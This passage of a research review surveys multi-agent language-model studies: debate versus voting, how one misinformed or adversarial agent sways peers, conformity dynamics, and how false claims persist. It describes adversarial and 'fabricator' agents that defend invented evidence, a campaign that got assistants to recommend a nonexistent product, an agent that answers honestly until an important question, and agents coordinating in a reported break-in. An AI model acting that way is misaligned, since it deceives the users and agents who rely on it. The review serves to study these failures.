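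With one misinformed agent, debating was never significantly better than this vote. On moral questions, debating was worse for all three models, by 7 to 12 points when the debate ended in a ballot. The misinformed agent could change its peers' minds in a debate, whereas in the vote they outnumbered it. With two or three misinformed agents, debating often did better than the vote, by up to 24 points with a ballot, though not for every model and task.

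When an uninformed agent disagreed with a peer, it was no more likely to adopt the peer's answer if that peer was misinformed. But misinformed agents disagreed with a given peer in 50% to 93% of cases, compared with 7% to 39% for uninformed agents, so they had many more chances to change a peer's answer. Frequent disagreement is therefore a second reason, besides persuasive skill, why an agent that is always wrong can do so much damage.

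### Chains, hierarchies and fully connected groups

How far an error spreads also depends on who reads whose work. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next; in a flat group, agents exchange messages; and in a hierarchy, one agent oversees or judges the others' work. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent faulty in two systems of each kind, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Performance fell by 23.7% in chains, 10.5% in flat groups and 5.5% in hierarchies.

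They credit the agent at the top, which sees several versions of an answer and can notice that one is wrong. This is plausible, but the systems differed in other ways too. In the chains, the faulty agent wrote the code that every later agent depended on. In the hierarchies, it was a debater or a solver, never the judge. One of the two chain systems and one of the two flat systems did only programming, where faults did the most damage (22.6%, compared with 4.7% in translation). This may have made the chain and flat structures look worse.

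How much harm a faulty agent does depends on its position. For example, suppose one of five agents, A, gives a wrong answer and sticks to it. The other four would each answer correctly on their own.

- In a chain that starts with A, suppose each later agent can redo the whole task and misses the error half of the time. The error survives all four checks about 6% of the time. If the later agents do only their own parts and just one is able to check A's work, it survives 50% of the time.
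- In a hierarchy where A is one of four workers, the lead reads one wrong answer and three right ones. If that misleads the lead one time in ten, the result is wrong 10% of the time. If A is the lead, the result is always wrong.
- In a fully connected group, suppose A wins over each right agent with a chance of 10% per round, and nobody switches back. A wrong majority needs two converts, which A has after one round about 5% of the time and after three rounds about 30% of the time.

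The probabilities are invented, but no structure is safest in every case. A chain can be safe if every agent checks the work, and a hierarchy fails if the agent at the top is faulty. Fully connected groups become more vulnerable the longer a stubborn agent can argue.

Later studies partly support this. *ResMAS* (2026) tested 30 random layouts and found that groups with more agents and more links generally withstood errors better. A hierarchy also withstood errors better than a centralized layout that used the same prompts. But *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) points out that changing the structure also changes how much agents communicate, unless the experimenter fixes the amount. A group with more links may do better just because its members read more answers.

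Errors occasionally improve performance. When Huang and colleagues inserted mistakes into the messages of a debate system running on GPT-3.5, its performance at judging texts rose by up to 12.1%. Visible mistakes may have prompted the other agents to check more carefully, but this finding does not establish that.

### False claims that outlast their source

In *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024) altered one of five agents in a chatroom so that it gave a false answer to a factual question and defended it with invented evidence. On one set of facts, the other agents later gave the false answer 38% to 51% of the time, depending on the model. In a test with one model, the rate fell from 46% in a group of two to 29% in a group of ten. Agents that store what they read can also pass on an error after the conversation ends.

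Ju's team then stored chats in which the false claim had spread and let agents search them when answering later questions. Only one of the 1,000 stored conversations concerned the claim, yet the agents repeated it in 27% to 51% of cases on the same set of facts. These rates apply only once a claim has spread in the chat. The models are also old and small, with seven or eight billion parameters.

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea with ten models, 540 invented claims and a simulated web that all agents could search. A few "fabricators" promoted a claim in messages and articles. The other agents could accept it, reject it or say they were unsure, and those that accepted it published articles of their own. In the worst case, 96.0% of the honest agents ended up accepting the claim. Acceptance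 barely declined after the fabricators stopped, because their articles and the agents' memories remained.

An agent that finds five articles supporting a claim on such a web cannot easily tell that all five go back to one fabricator. But Yu and colleagues report that acceptance stayed high even when honest agents published nothing, so this feedback cannot be the whole explanation.

The study compared a fully connected network, a tree and two linked communities, and found that the structure affected how fast claims spread. Since every agent could search the same web, a claim could reach agents whose neighbours had never mentioned it. Unlike in most quiz experiments, the honest agents did not start with a right answer to share. Extra links can spread a correction only if an agent in the group has one, which may be why more links helped in *ResMAS*, where agents could solve the problem themselves.

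Similar manipulation has already worked on AI assistants. Yu and colleagues cite a 2026 investigation in which paid services posted many articles online promoting a smart wristband that did not exist, and several assistants then recommended it.

### How often would a real group face this?

Ko's adversaries are always wrong and always support one another, so the harm in a working system depends on how often such a group appears. In Ko's MMLU-Pro results, five honest peers raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 4.8 points, and a group with three adversaries lowered it by 7.1. Consulting peers would help GPT-4o overall unless more than about 40% of its groups contained three adversaries. Qwen2.5-14B gained only 0.1 points from honest peers and lost 15.1 with three adversaries, so consulting peers would hurt it if even 1% of its groups contained three adversaries.

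Live groups contain peers who object, and a correct objection can spread too. On Becker's two-option commonsense questions, a single agent with a true passage gave the group 48% to 81% of the benefit it got when all three agents had one. A single agent with a false passage caused 25% to 28% of the loss seen when all three had one. The difference was smaller on factual questions, and one of the three models showed no difference there.

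But objectors don't always prevail. In *SLMJury* (2026), copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, debated with no adversary among them. When they disagreed at first, wrong peers swayed the correct agent in 35% to 40% of cases. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, from 87.8% to 87.0%, partly because groups that all started with the right answer didn't debate further. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that live, unscripted debates among three agents made unanimous wrong answers more common.

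In other respects, the experiments may understate the danger. Ko and colleagues note that their adversaries were ordinary models following a prompt, and that a model trained to deceive might argue better. An adversary could also answer honestly until an important question came up. Under the earlier formula for track records, after ten right answers in a row on four-option questions, the adversary's next answer would multiply the odds of that answer being right by 33, compared with 3 for a stranger's answer.

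## What happens when every agent watches the others?

In an experiment with scripted peers, only the subject model can change its answer, but in a live group every agent may revise at once, and each change alters what the others see next. If each agent leans a little towards the larger side, that side grows, and the others then see a bigger lead. Whether the group reaches agreement depends on how strongly the agents lean towards the larger side.

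### A choice between two letters

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, measured this lean in groups of copies of one model. Half the agents started with one option and half with the other. A program then picked an agent at random and showed it a list of all the other agents, under random names, and the option each supported. The prompt called the other agents "friends" and asked which opinion the agent wanted to support, without telling it to agree with anyone. The agent's reply became its new choice, and the program picked another agent. The agents had no memory, and the prompt left out their own previous choice.

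The options were the letters k and z, because models choosing between "yes" and "no" strongly preferred "yes" whatever the group chose. The researchers also swapped the letters at random during a run to cancel any remaining preference.

In groups of 50 agents, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in all 20 runs, within about ten choices per agent. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. Llama 3 70B moved towards agreement but did not reach it in time.

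Neither letter is better, so an agent makes no error by joining the majority. Following the majority is a sensible way to settle on a file format, for example. The experiment therefore measures conformity, but it cannot show whether agents would give up a better answer for a worse one.

### The majority force

One rule describes the choices of nearly all the models. Let m be an option's lead, meaning its supporters minus the other option's supporters, divided by the size of the group. It runs from −1 to 1. The chance that an agent chooses the option is

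P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that equals 0 at 0 and levels off at −1 and 1. β is the majority force. If β is zero, the agent chooses either option with equal probability, and if β is very large, it always joins the majority.

Suppose 30 of 50 agents support k, so that m = 0.2. An agent with β = 0.5 then chooses k with a probability of about 0.55. That is less than the 60% of agents who currently support k, so the lead shrinks as agents choose again. With β = 2 the probability is about 0.69, so the lead grows, which makes the next agent even more likely to pick k. The threshold between these two outcomes is β = 1. Physicists know both the rule and this threshold from the Curie-Weiss model of magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of all the others.

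A majority force above 1 produces a lasting majority but not necessarily a unanimous one. An agent facing a nearly unanimous group still picks the other option with a chance of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about Ne^(−2β) dissenters at any time. That number falls to one when

β = (log N)/2

where log is the natural logarithm. This is the second threshold, which De Marzo's team derived from the size of the random fluctuations. Above it, the last few dissenters soon happen to agree with the rest. Below it, the group has to wait for a rare coincidence, and the expected wait grows exponentially with its size. The table applies the rule to three values of β.

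| β | Chance of joining a side with 60% support | Long-run share on the larger side | Average dissenters among 50 | Average dissenters among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | About half | About 25 | About 500 |
| 2 | 69% | 98% | 1 | 21 |
| 3.5 | 80% | 99.9% | 0.05 | 0.9 |

### How large a group can agree?

A larger group needs a stronger majority force to become unanimous, but for most models the force weakens as the group grows. A model's limit is the group size at which this force drops to the second threshold. De Marzo and colleagues put the limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the force was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested.

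They report that the limit grows exponentially with a model's general ability. Part of that growth comes from the formula. The three models have majority forces (β) of about 1.7, 2.2 and 3.5 at their limits, so a limit of 1,000 corresponds to only about twice the β of a limit of 30. The limit also requires unanimity, so a group of 1,000 in which 980 agents agree counts as having failed.

Why β falls in larger groups is unclear. To test whether models lose count in long lists, the researchers asked them to name the most frequent letter in a sequence. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could not follow the majority even in groups of 20, found the right letter 80% of the time in nearly balanced sequences of 501 letters, slightly more often than GPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo. Poor counting therefore does not explain which models follow the majority. But this control used a bare sequence and asked for the majority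 outright. The original prompt did not say what the list was for, and a longer list may make the count seem less relevant.

There is no right answer here, so the votes are not evidence for anything. If the agents treated them as independent evidence anyway, one would expect a rise rather than a fall as the group grows, because a 60–40 split is a lead of 2 votes in a group of ten but 200 votes in a group of 1,000, which would be far stronger evidence.

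These limits describe models from 2023 and 2024. The figure for GPT-4 Turbo at 1,000 agents comes from a single run, and two of five prompt wordings gave Llama 3 70B a very different curve. The study, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia), was published in *Science Advances* in August 2026. According to its abstract, the limit for advanced models is above 1,000 agents.

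The AlphaGalileo press release *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* compares this with the 150 to 200 people with whom a person can maintain relationships. The comparison is loose because the agents had no relationships to maintain. They read a complete list of votes and picked a letter. A large crowd of people with a running tally might also manage that. In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, De Marzo told Dolan (2026) that majority-following is "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself".

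### Groups that settle against their own preference

Real options are rarely as neutral as k and z. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions on subjects such as the environment and social justice. They added a bias, h, which is positive if the model prefers the first option:

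P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

Suppose β = 2 and h = 0.2. In an evenly split group, an agent chooses its preferred option 69% of the time. If 95% of the others oppose that option, the agent chooses it only 6% of the time. A group that starts with this majority keeps it, with about 94% of agents supporting the option they would usually reject in an evenly split group. If h is 0.3 instead, the majority does not last.

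The more strongly a model follows majorities (the higher its majority force, β), the stronger its preference must be to prevent a lasting false majority. With β = 2, a false majority can last only if agents in an evenly split group would choose the preferred option less than about 74% of the time. With β = 3, that threshold rises to about 93%.

Groups of 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B behaved as the theory predicts. When they started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they settled on the first. When 90% started with the second, nearly all stayed with it. When the choice was between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", they chose renewable energy from every starting point. For Gemma, more than 60% of opinion pairs fell in the range where a false majority can last, compared with 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for a ChatGPT model.

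The researchers call such an outcome "misaligned", meaning contrary to the group's own leaning, not unsafe. Neither position on gender is a safety failure, and if a group adopts the one it usually rejects, that doesn't show it would endorse something harmful. A firmly trained refusal might act like the strong preference for renewable energy, but that would need a separate test.

The experiments also added agents that never changed their opinion and later removed them. In the gender example, adding 35 such agents to the 50 Gemma agents made the group switch sides, and it did not switch back when they left. In the energy example, even 225 could not produce a lasting change. The paper warns that "small numbers" of adversaries can tip a group, but the 35 newcomers made up 41% of the enlarged group. As with the false claims that outlasted their fabricators, the effect persisted after its cause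 was removed, but here the agents stored nothing, so the only trace of the manipulation was the remaining agents' current choices.

### Conventions that start in pairs

In many systems, no agent sees the whole group. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) uses a naming game in which two randomly chosen agents each say one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five encounters, and the prompt never mentions a wider group.

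Earlier work by the same group found that such encounters can produce a convention shared by a whole population, and that the population can favour one of two words even when individual agents favour neither. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that this work also showed that a committed minority of scripted agents that always say the same word can overturn a convention.

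Flint and colleagues found that interaction among agents can strengthen, create or reverse a preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". GPT-4o was initially neutral between "White" and "African". Groups of three settled on "African" 60% of the time, and this rose to 72% for groups of ten and 98% for groups of 100. Groups of 1,000 practically always settled on it.

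A reversal is possible because the researchers measured the individual preference with an empty memory, while nearly every later choice depends on what the agent remembers. A model that starts by favouring one word might stick more firmly to the other after a successful match. Luck in the first few encounters often decides the outcome in a small group, but it averages out in a large one, so even a slight pull towards one word prevails. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

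To reach such sizes, the researchers recorded each model's answer probabilities for every possible memory and had a program sample from them. Smaller runs with the models themselves gave similar results.

De Marzo's large groups fail to agree, while Flint's agree more predictably as they grow. The difference probably comes from what each agent reads. De Marzo's list gets longer with every new agent, while an agent in Flint's naming game always reads five encounters. But the naming game also rewards agreement, so comparing the two experiments does not isolate the effect of the list.

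### Which model's choice wins?

All these groups consisted of copies of one model. Minegishi and colleagues mixed a large, a medium and a small model from the same family, with eight agents of each. Every agent's memory began with 20 copies of its own model's label, a meaningless string of five letters. At each step, one agent output a label and another added it to its memory, until the population agreed.

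In all seven families, including GPT-5 and Claude 5, the strongest model's label won most often. In groups split evenly between two models, the larger model's label won 67% to 83% of the time. With three models of nearly equal size from different families, the labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, which is not clearly different from chance.

The labels had no meaning, so better arguments or knowledge cannot explain the result. The researchers attribute it to consistency. Suppose two agents each have a memory in which 70% of the entries are their own label. If one repeats its label 70% of the time and the other 95% of the time, the second spreads its label faster. Larger models repeat the most common entry in their context more reliably, so they end up leading the others. This fits De Marzo's finding that more capable models have a stronger majority force.

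The experiment suggests that in a mixed system the strongest model may set conventions even if no one gave it that role. It does not show that other agents would follow a large model when they have good reasons to disagree, because the agents could exchange only single labels.

### When agents want different outcomes

In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) gave agents a reason to hold out for the colour they preferred. In each game, 36 agents chose red or blue and saw only their neighbours' choices. If all agreed within 50 rounds, those who preferred the winning colour earned £0.20 and the others £0.15. Otherwise, no agent earned anything.

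Six open models, most of them from 2024, reached consensus in only 165 of 2,160 games (8%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 129 of 180 (72%). People in comparable experiments succeeded in 18% to 95% of games, depending on the conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol went against the majority of its neighbours far less often than the other models did, and across all the games, consensus was more common when this happened less. Conformity was the profitable strategy here because it could earn a player £0.15 instead of nothing.

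But following one's neighbours can also keep the whole group from agreeing. One network consisted of nine clusters of four agents, with a single link from each cluster to the next. If one cluster is red and the next is blue, even the agents on the border see mostly their own colour, so none has a reason to change. Without messages, GPT-5.6 Sol never reached consensus on this network, although it did in 51 of 60 games on two better-connected ones. When agents could message their neighbours, it reached consensus in 18 of 30 games on the clustered network and in all 60 on the others. The agents often described what was happening elsewhere, so the receiver could learn that its local majority was not the majority of the group.

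The researchers also gave the five best-connected agents a different colour preference from the other 31. The open models then reached consensus in 26 of 180 games, always on the majority's colour, whereas well-connected minorities often win in human experiments. This doesn't contradict the work on committed minorities, because those agents never changed their word, while these five could switch colours.

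Jones and colleagues chose GPT-5.6 Sol partly because of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated with one another, according to the investigators' reports that the paper cites. The break-in shows that agents can begin to work together without being told to, but conformity may not have been the cause, since agents with the same training and task may cooperate without any of them yielding to a majority.

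### When one option is right

When a question has a right answer, agents can consider more than how many others chose each option. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, had groups of 32 agents answer two-option mathematics questions over eight rounds of messages. Each message gave the sender's current answer and one reason for it. The researchers gave each agent the worked solution to a different problem, so that the agents varied in expertise, and labelled some of their connections friendly and others unfriendly.

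Majorities that began with a wrong answer switched to the correct one more often than majorities that began with the correct answer switched to a wrong one. The researchers fitted a rule much like De Marzo's, with one term for each agent's own leaning and others for its neighbours' influence. Agents with the correct answer had more influence than those with a wrong one. Their reasons may have been better, or a correct reason may have helped the receiver solve the problem itself. A rule that only counts how many agents hold each answer would miss this difference. When the same kind of group discussed political statements, which have no agreed answer, opinions often drifted towards the political right. The four models, which included GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1-8B, were small or dated.

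However, an individual agent that can find the right answer alone may still follow a group to a wrong one. Dolan describes another study by De Marzo's group, not yet peer-reviewed, in which models compared lines and solved two other visual tasks. They answered perfectly alone, so trouble seeing the lines cannot explain their later errors. They began to give wrong answers when the prompt said that a group had chosen them, especially a group of "scientists" or "judges" rather than "kids" or "chatbots".

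This test again had one model facing a scripted group. If every agent can solve a task alone, a live group starts out unanimous and right, so there is no wrong majority to follow. A wrong majority could form only if the question were hard enough for many agents to get it wrong at first, or if the group included agents that never change their answers.

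## Is a group of models more accurate when it discusses or when it votes?

When agents disagree, a designer can count their answers immediately or let them read each other's work first. Discussion could help if right answers come with better reasons, but it also exposes agents who have the right answer to the pressures described in earlier sections. Voting on separate answers avoids those pressures, but it cannot select a right answer that only a few agents found.

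### The first debates

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the form of debate that most later studies use. In it, copies of one model revise their answers over a fixed number of rounds.

In one example, two agents had to count the gems in a chest that held 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent first answered 225, and the other gave the correct answer, 595. After reading the other agent's work, the first agent corrected the number of rubies but made a new mistake with the emeralds and answered 560. It reached 595 one round later. A vote on their first answers would have been a tie.

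Three copies of a ChatGPT model scored 81.8% on arithmetic after two rounds of debate, compared with 67.0% for one agent and 69.0% for a majority vote. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, debate scored 85.0%, one agent 77.0% and a majority vote 81.0%. In some cases the agents all started with wrong answers and reached the right one through debate, which a vote on their first answers could not have done.

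However, the vote used only three answers, while three agents debating for two rounds write at least six. By the jury theorem, extra answers can make a vote more accurate without any discussion, so the comparison is fair only if the vote uses as many answers as the debate.

The way a program extracts the answers can also decide whether debate or voting scores higher. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, scored GSM8K with the extraction rules from Du's study, and debate beat voting, 75.3% to 67.0%. When they told the agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, voting won, 94.0% to 88.7%. Some of debate's early advantage may therefore have come from correct answers that the program failed to read.

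### What discussion adds to a vote

Choi and colleagues gave seven sets of questions to groups of five copies of a small model. They compared a vote on the five copies' first answers with a vote taken after several rounds of debate, in which every copy read all the others' answers. The copies wrote many more answers when they debated, so this comparison favours debate.

| Model | One agent | Vote on first answers | Debate, two rounds | Debate, five rounds |
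|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Qwen's higher average from voting came from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the two-round debate 76%. On the other six sets, the vote averaged 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. Llama's vote still led by about 2.5 points without arithmetic. With three GPT-4 agents on four sets of questions, debate and voting differed by at most about 1.5 points.

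*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared debate with voting, using the same number of answers for each. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, and the vote was taken among nine separate answers from the same model. The study tested 23 open-weight models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters, including several that reason at length before answering.

| Questions | One agent | Debate | Vote of nine |
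|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| GPQA | 49.1% | 54.3% | 54.9% |

Debate usually beat a single agent, but voting did as well as debate or better. The only statistically significant difference between the two was voting's lead on CommonsenseQA. Debate also processed 3.4 times as much text as voting and took 1.6 times as long, because agents in a debate reread each other's responses.

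Two technical faults had distorted the first results. Some debates grew longer than the models could read, so the models returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. Fixing this cut debate's average deficit against voting from 1.84 points to 0.06. On GPQA, a limit on reasoning length had instead lowered the vote's accuracy, giving debate an apparent lead of about 3 points. The effects of faults like these are larger than most of the differences that studies of debate report.

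*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate was only slightly more accurate than voting overall, because gains on many questions were largely offset by losses on others. If designers could predict which questions would benefit, they could hold debates only on those. The study tried to predict this from three independent answers, but could identify only cases where debate would do no harm.

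### Why beliefs might stay level

Choi and colleagues explain the tie with a mathematical model of debate. In the model, each agent is an urn of balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent's belief in the right answer, p, is the share of its balls in that answer's colour, and it gives that answer with probability p. After each round, the agent adds one ball of the matching colour for every answer it has seen, including its own.

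1. An agent's urn holds s balls, so sp of them stand for the right answer.
2. The agent sees n answers. If all the agents are copies that see the same answers, they all have belief p, so on average np of these answers are right.
3. The agent's urn then holds s + n balls, of which sp + np on average stand for the right answer.
4. Its expected new belief is therefore

(sp + np)/(s + n) = p

A quantity is a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value. Any one debate can move beliefs up or down, but the average belief over many debates stays where it began.

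Suppose three agents choose between two options, and each starts with three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one. Each agent's belief in the right answer is then 60%. The table shows how one exchange can change this belief.

| Right answers among the three | Chance | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 75.0% |

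The new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, still average 60%. After a second exchange, the belief can range from 27% to 82%, again with an average of 60%.

The exchange makes the vote slightly less accurate, even though the average belief stays the same. A majority vote on the three agents' first answers is right 64.8% of the time, but this falls to 64.2% after one exchange because the agents now tend to be wrong at the same time. If the discussion ended with everyone copying one agent at random, the vote would be right 60% of the time, the same as a single agent.

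The proof assumes that agents answer in proportion to their beliefs, that the agents they listen to have the same average belief as they do, and that every answer counts for one ball, whether it is right or wrong and however well someone argues for it. The last assumption matters most. If right answers were more persuasive than wrong ones, beliefs would drift towards the truth. The proof therefore applies only when arguments carry no more weight than bare votes, and it does not show that discussion is useless.

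The theorem also concerns the average agent's accuracy rather than the accuracy of the group's final answer. If the three agents all adopt the majority's first answer, each agent's accuracy rises from 60% to 64.8%. This breaks the martingale, but the group is no more accurate than if it had voted. Agents adopting the majority's answer may explain much of the improvement that debates show over a single agent.

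### Where the assumptions fail

Choi and colleagues report that the agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat over five rounds, as the theorem predicts. This was true on most sets of questions, but on formal logic the Qwen agents' average fell in every round, from 49.4% to 40.5%. On arithmetic, Qwen scored 81.4% alone, while the five agents averaged 54.0% in the first round of the debate. The paper counts that round as coming after the first exchange, so the largest change may have happened just before the flat curve starts.

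Beliefs can also drift towards the truth. El and colleagues found that agents with the right answer to a maths problem had more influence than agents with a wrong one. In Ferreira and colleagues' debates, agents corrected a wrong answer in 7.6% of agent–question pairs and abandoned a right one in 4.0%. Debate still did not beat the vote, which fits the earlier example in which individual agents become more accurate just by joining the majority.

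Choi and colleagues also tested an artificial debate in which agents could not change a correct answer once they had given it. After five rounds, this raised Qwen's accuracy on formal logic from 50.0% to 68.3%. A real system could not use this method without already knowing the answers, because it lets agents keep guessing until they are right. In a version that needs no answer key, agents that had agreed with the majority kept their answers. This raised Qwen's average accuracy after two rounds from 73.3% to 76.3%, about the same as the plain vote.

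### When discussion lowers accuracy

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed ten different groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each group answered 100 questions from each of three sets, five times. The researchers compared each group's vote before debating with its vote after two rounds of debate.

| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
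| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% to 74.8% | 81.4% to 82.2% | 94.0% to 94.4% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6% to 72.4% | 82.8% to 80.8% | 93.4% to 93.0% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% to 46.8% | 40.0% to 28.0% | 61.0% to 64.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% to 65.4% | 57.8% to 63.4% | 86.8% to 90.2% |

Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and question set, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. Agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and were most likely to do so when nobody else in the group agreed with them.

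Wynn and colleagues stress that debate can reduce accuracy even when strong models outnumber weak ones. The evidence is thin, because the losses with two GPT-4o-mini agents and one Mistral are about the size of the standard errors. The large losses came in groups with at most one GPT-4o-mini agent. In such groups, the majority is more often wrong, and an agent with the right answer is more often the only one who has it.

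Ferreira and colleagues also found that the effect of debate depended on the models' strength, in a study of 80 teams of three different models. The debates scored 88.4% on average, while a vote among nine separate answers from the same models scored 89.4%. Debate lowered the scores of teams with one middling and two weak models by 2.9 points. It raised the scores of teams with three strong models by 0.4 points. This was the only significant gain among ten kinds of team, and it was small enough to be luck.

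Mixing model families did improve accuracy, but voting was enough to get this benefit without any discussion. On some knowledge questions, weaker teams beat their own best member by at least ten points, and a vote among the same models did even better. In a test of different debate lengths, average accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange and stayed level through the fifth round.

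### What a vote cannot do

In all these questions, every agent had the same information. The case for discussion is stronger when one agent has something the others lack, such as a proof. Suppose each of three agents solves a two-option problem with a valid proof 40% of the time and otherwise gives the wrong answer. A majority vote among the three is right 35% of the time, and a majority vote among nine such agents is right only 27% of the time. If one valid proof always convinces everyone, three agents who discuss the problem are right 78% of the time.

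This argument holds only if the agents can recognise a valid proof. If they can, the designer could also have one agent check nine separate solutions, which in this example would find a right answer 99% of the time. So the advantage comes from checking, and discussion is one way to get solutions checked.

Agents may also hold different facts. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts everyone knows point to a wrong option and only the combined private facts reveal the right one. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis that found human groups in such tasks talk much more about shared facts than private ones.

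Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built 65 tasks of this kind for *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. In one, four agents choose between a hill, a town and a city as a place of shelter. All of them know that the town and city are well supplied and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to the hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't. The first knows that the river is almost level with the bridge to the city, the second that a dam is about to release water, the third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to the town, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. Only the hill can be reached safely, by its driveway.

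Before discussion, agents from the 15 tested models were right only 8% to 22% of the time, so a vote would usually have failed. Discussion raised average accuracy to 30.1%, but a single agent with all the facts reached 80.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 67.1% after discussion, while some GPT-5 variants gained little from discussion despite doing well with complete information.

The agents could use the facts but often failed to mention them. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 groups were right 3.7% of the time after an ordinary discussion. When the researchers attached everything each agent knew to its first message, accuracy rose to 92.6%. It was 80.0% when each agent instead stated one or two important facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong.

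Ordinary discussions often ended too soon, with agents agreeing on the option the shared facts favoured. Longer discussions did not solve this. On three tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy peaked at 23.3% after 15 rounds and fell to 13.3% after 20. Making one of the four agents a deliberate dissenter raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 49.2%, but the same change cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

These tasks exaggerate how badly voting does in ordinary work. GPT-4.1 wrote most of them, and Li and colleagues kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents nearly always failed without the missing facts. If all the facts fit into one prompt, a designer can avoid the problem by giving them to every agent at the start.

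### Weighting votes by confidence

A simple vote counts a strong agent no more than a weak one. In a weighted vote, each agent adds a weight to its chosen answer, and the answer with the largest total wins. *Specialists Outperform Generalists in Ensemble Classification* (2021) traces the best weights for two options to work from the early 1980s. If an agent is right with probability p, its weight should be

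w = log[p/(1 − p)]

Suppose one agent is right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time. A simple majority vote is right 79% of the time. A weighted vote gives them weights of 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the strong agent always decides and the group is right 90% of the time. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) notes that the weighting formula assumes independent errors. Copies that repeat each other's mistakes would together receive too much weight.

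With K options, the formula becomes log[p(K − 1)/(1 − p)]. This is the logarithm of the factor by which a peer's answer multiplied the odds in the earlier worked example, so adding the weights is the same as multiplying the factors. An agent that is right 40% of the time on four-option questions does better than chance, but the two-option formula gives it a negative weight, so its vote for an answer counts against that answer. In Ferreira and colleagues' mixed teams, using the two-option formula by mistake made the vote 1.7 points worse than a simple majority.

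Weighting each vote in proportion to the model's accuracy modestly increased voting's lead over debate, from 1.0 to 1.35 points in teams of three different models and from 2.2 to 3.4 points in teams built from two. The result for three models held when the researchers took the weights from one set of questions and applied them to another.

A vote can also weight each answer by the agent's confidence in it, which can vary from question to question. This helps only if confident answers are right more often. Suppose one agent is right 60% of the time but always reports 95% confidence, while two others are right 80% of the time and report 80%. Under the formula, the first agent outvotes the other two even when they agree, so the group is right only 60% of the time, compared with 83% under a simple majority vote.

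*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared training methods that produced nearly equal accuracy. It found that confidence-weighted voting helped some much more than others, and helped most when a method's confidence best tracked correctness. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) reports that patterns of agreement between models can give better estimates of correctness than their raw confidence, but learning those patterns requires questions with known answers.

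Weighting votes by confidence is safer if the confidence is measured before any discussion, because Kumaran's experiment suggested that a model may be too sure of an answer it adopted from an adviser.

### Choosing a procedure

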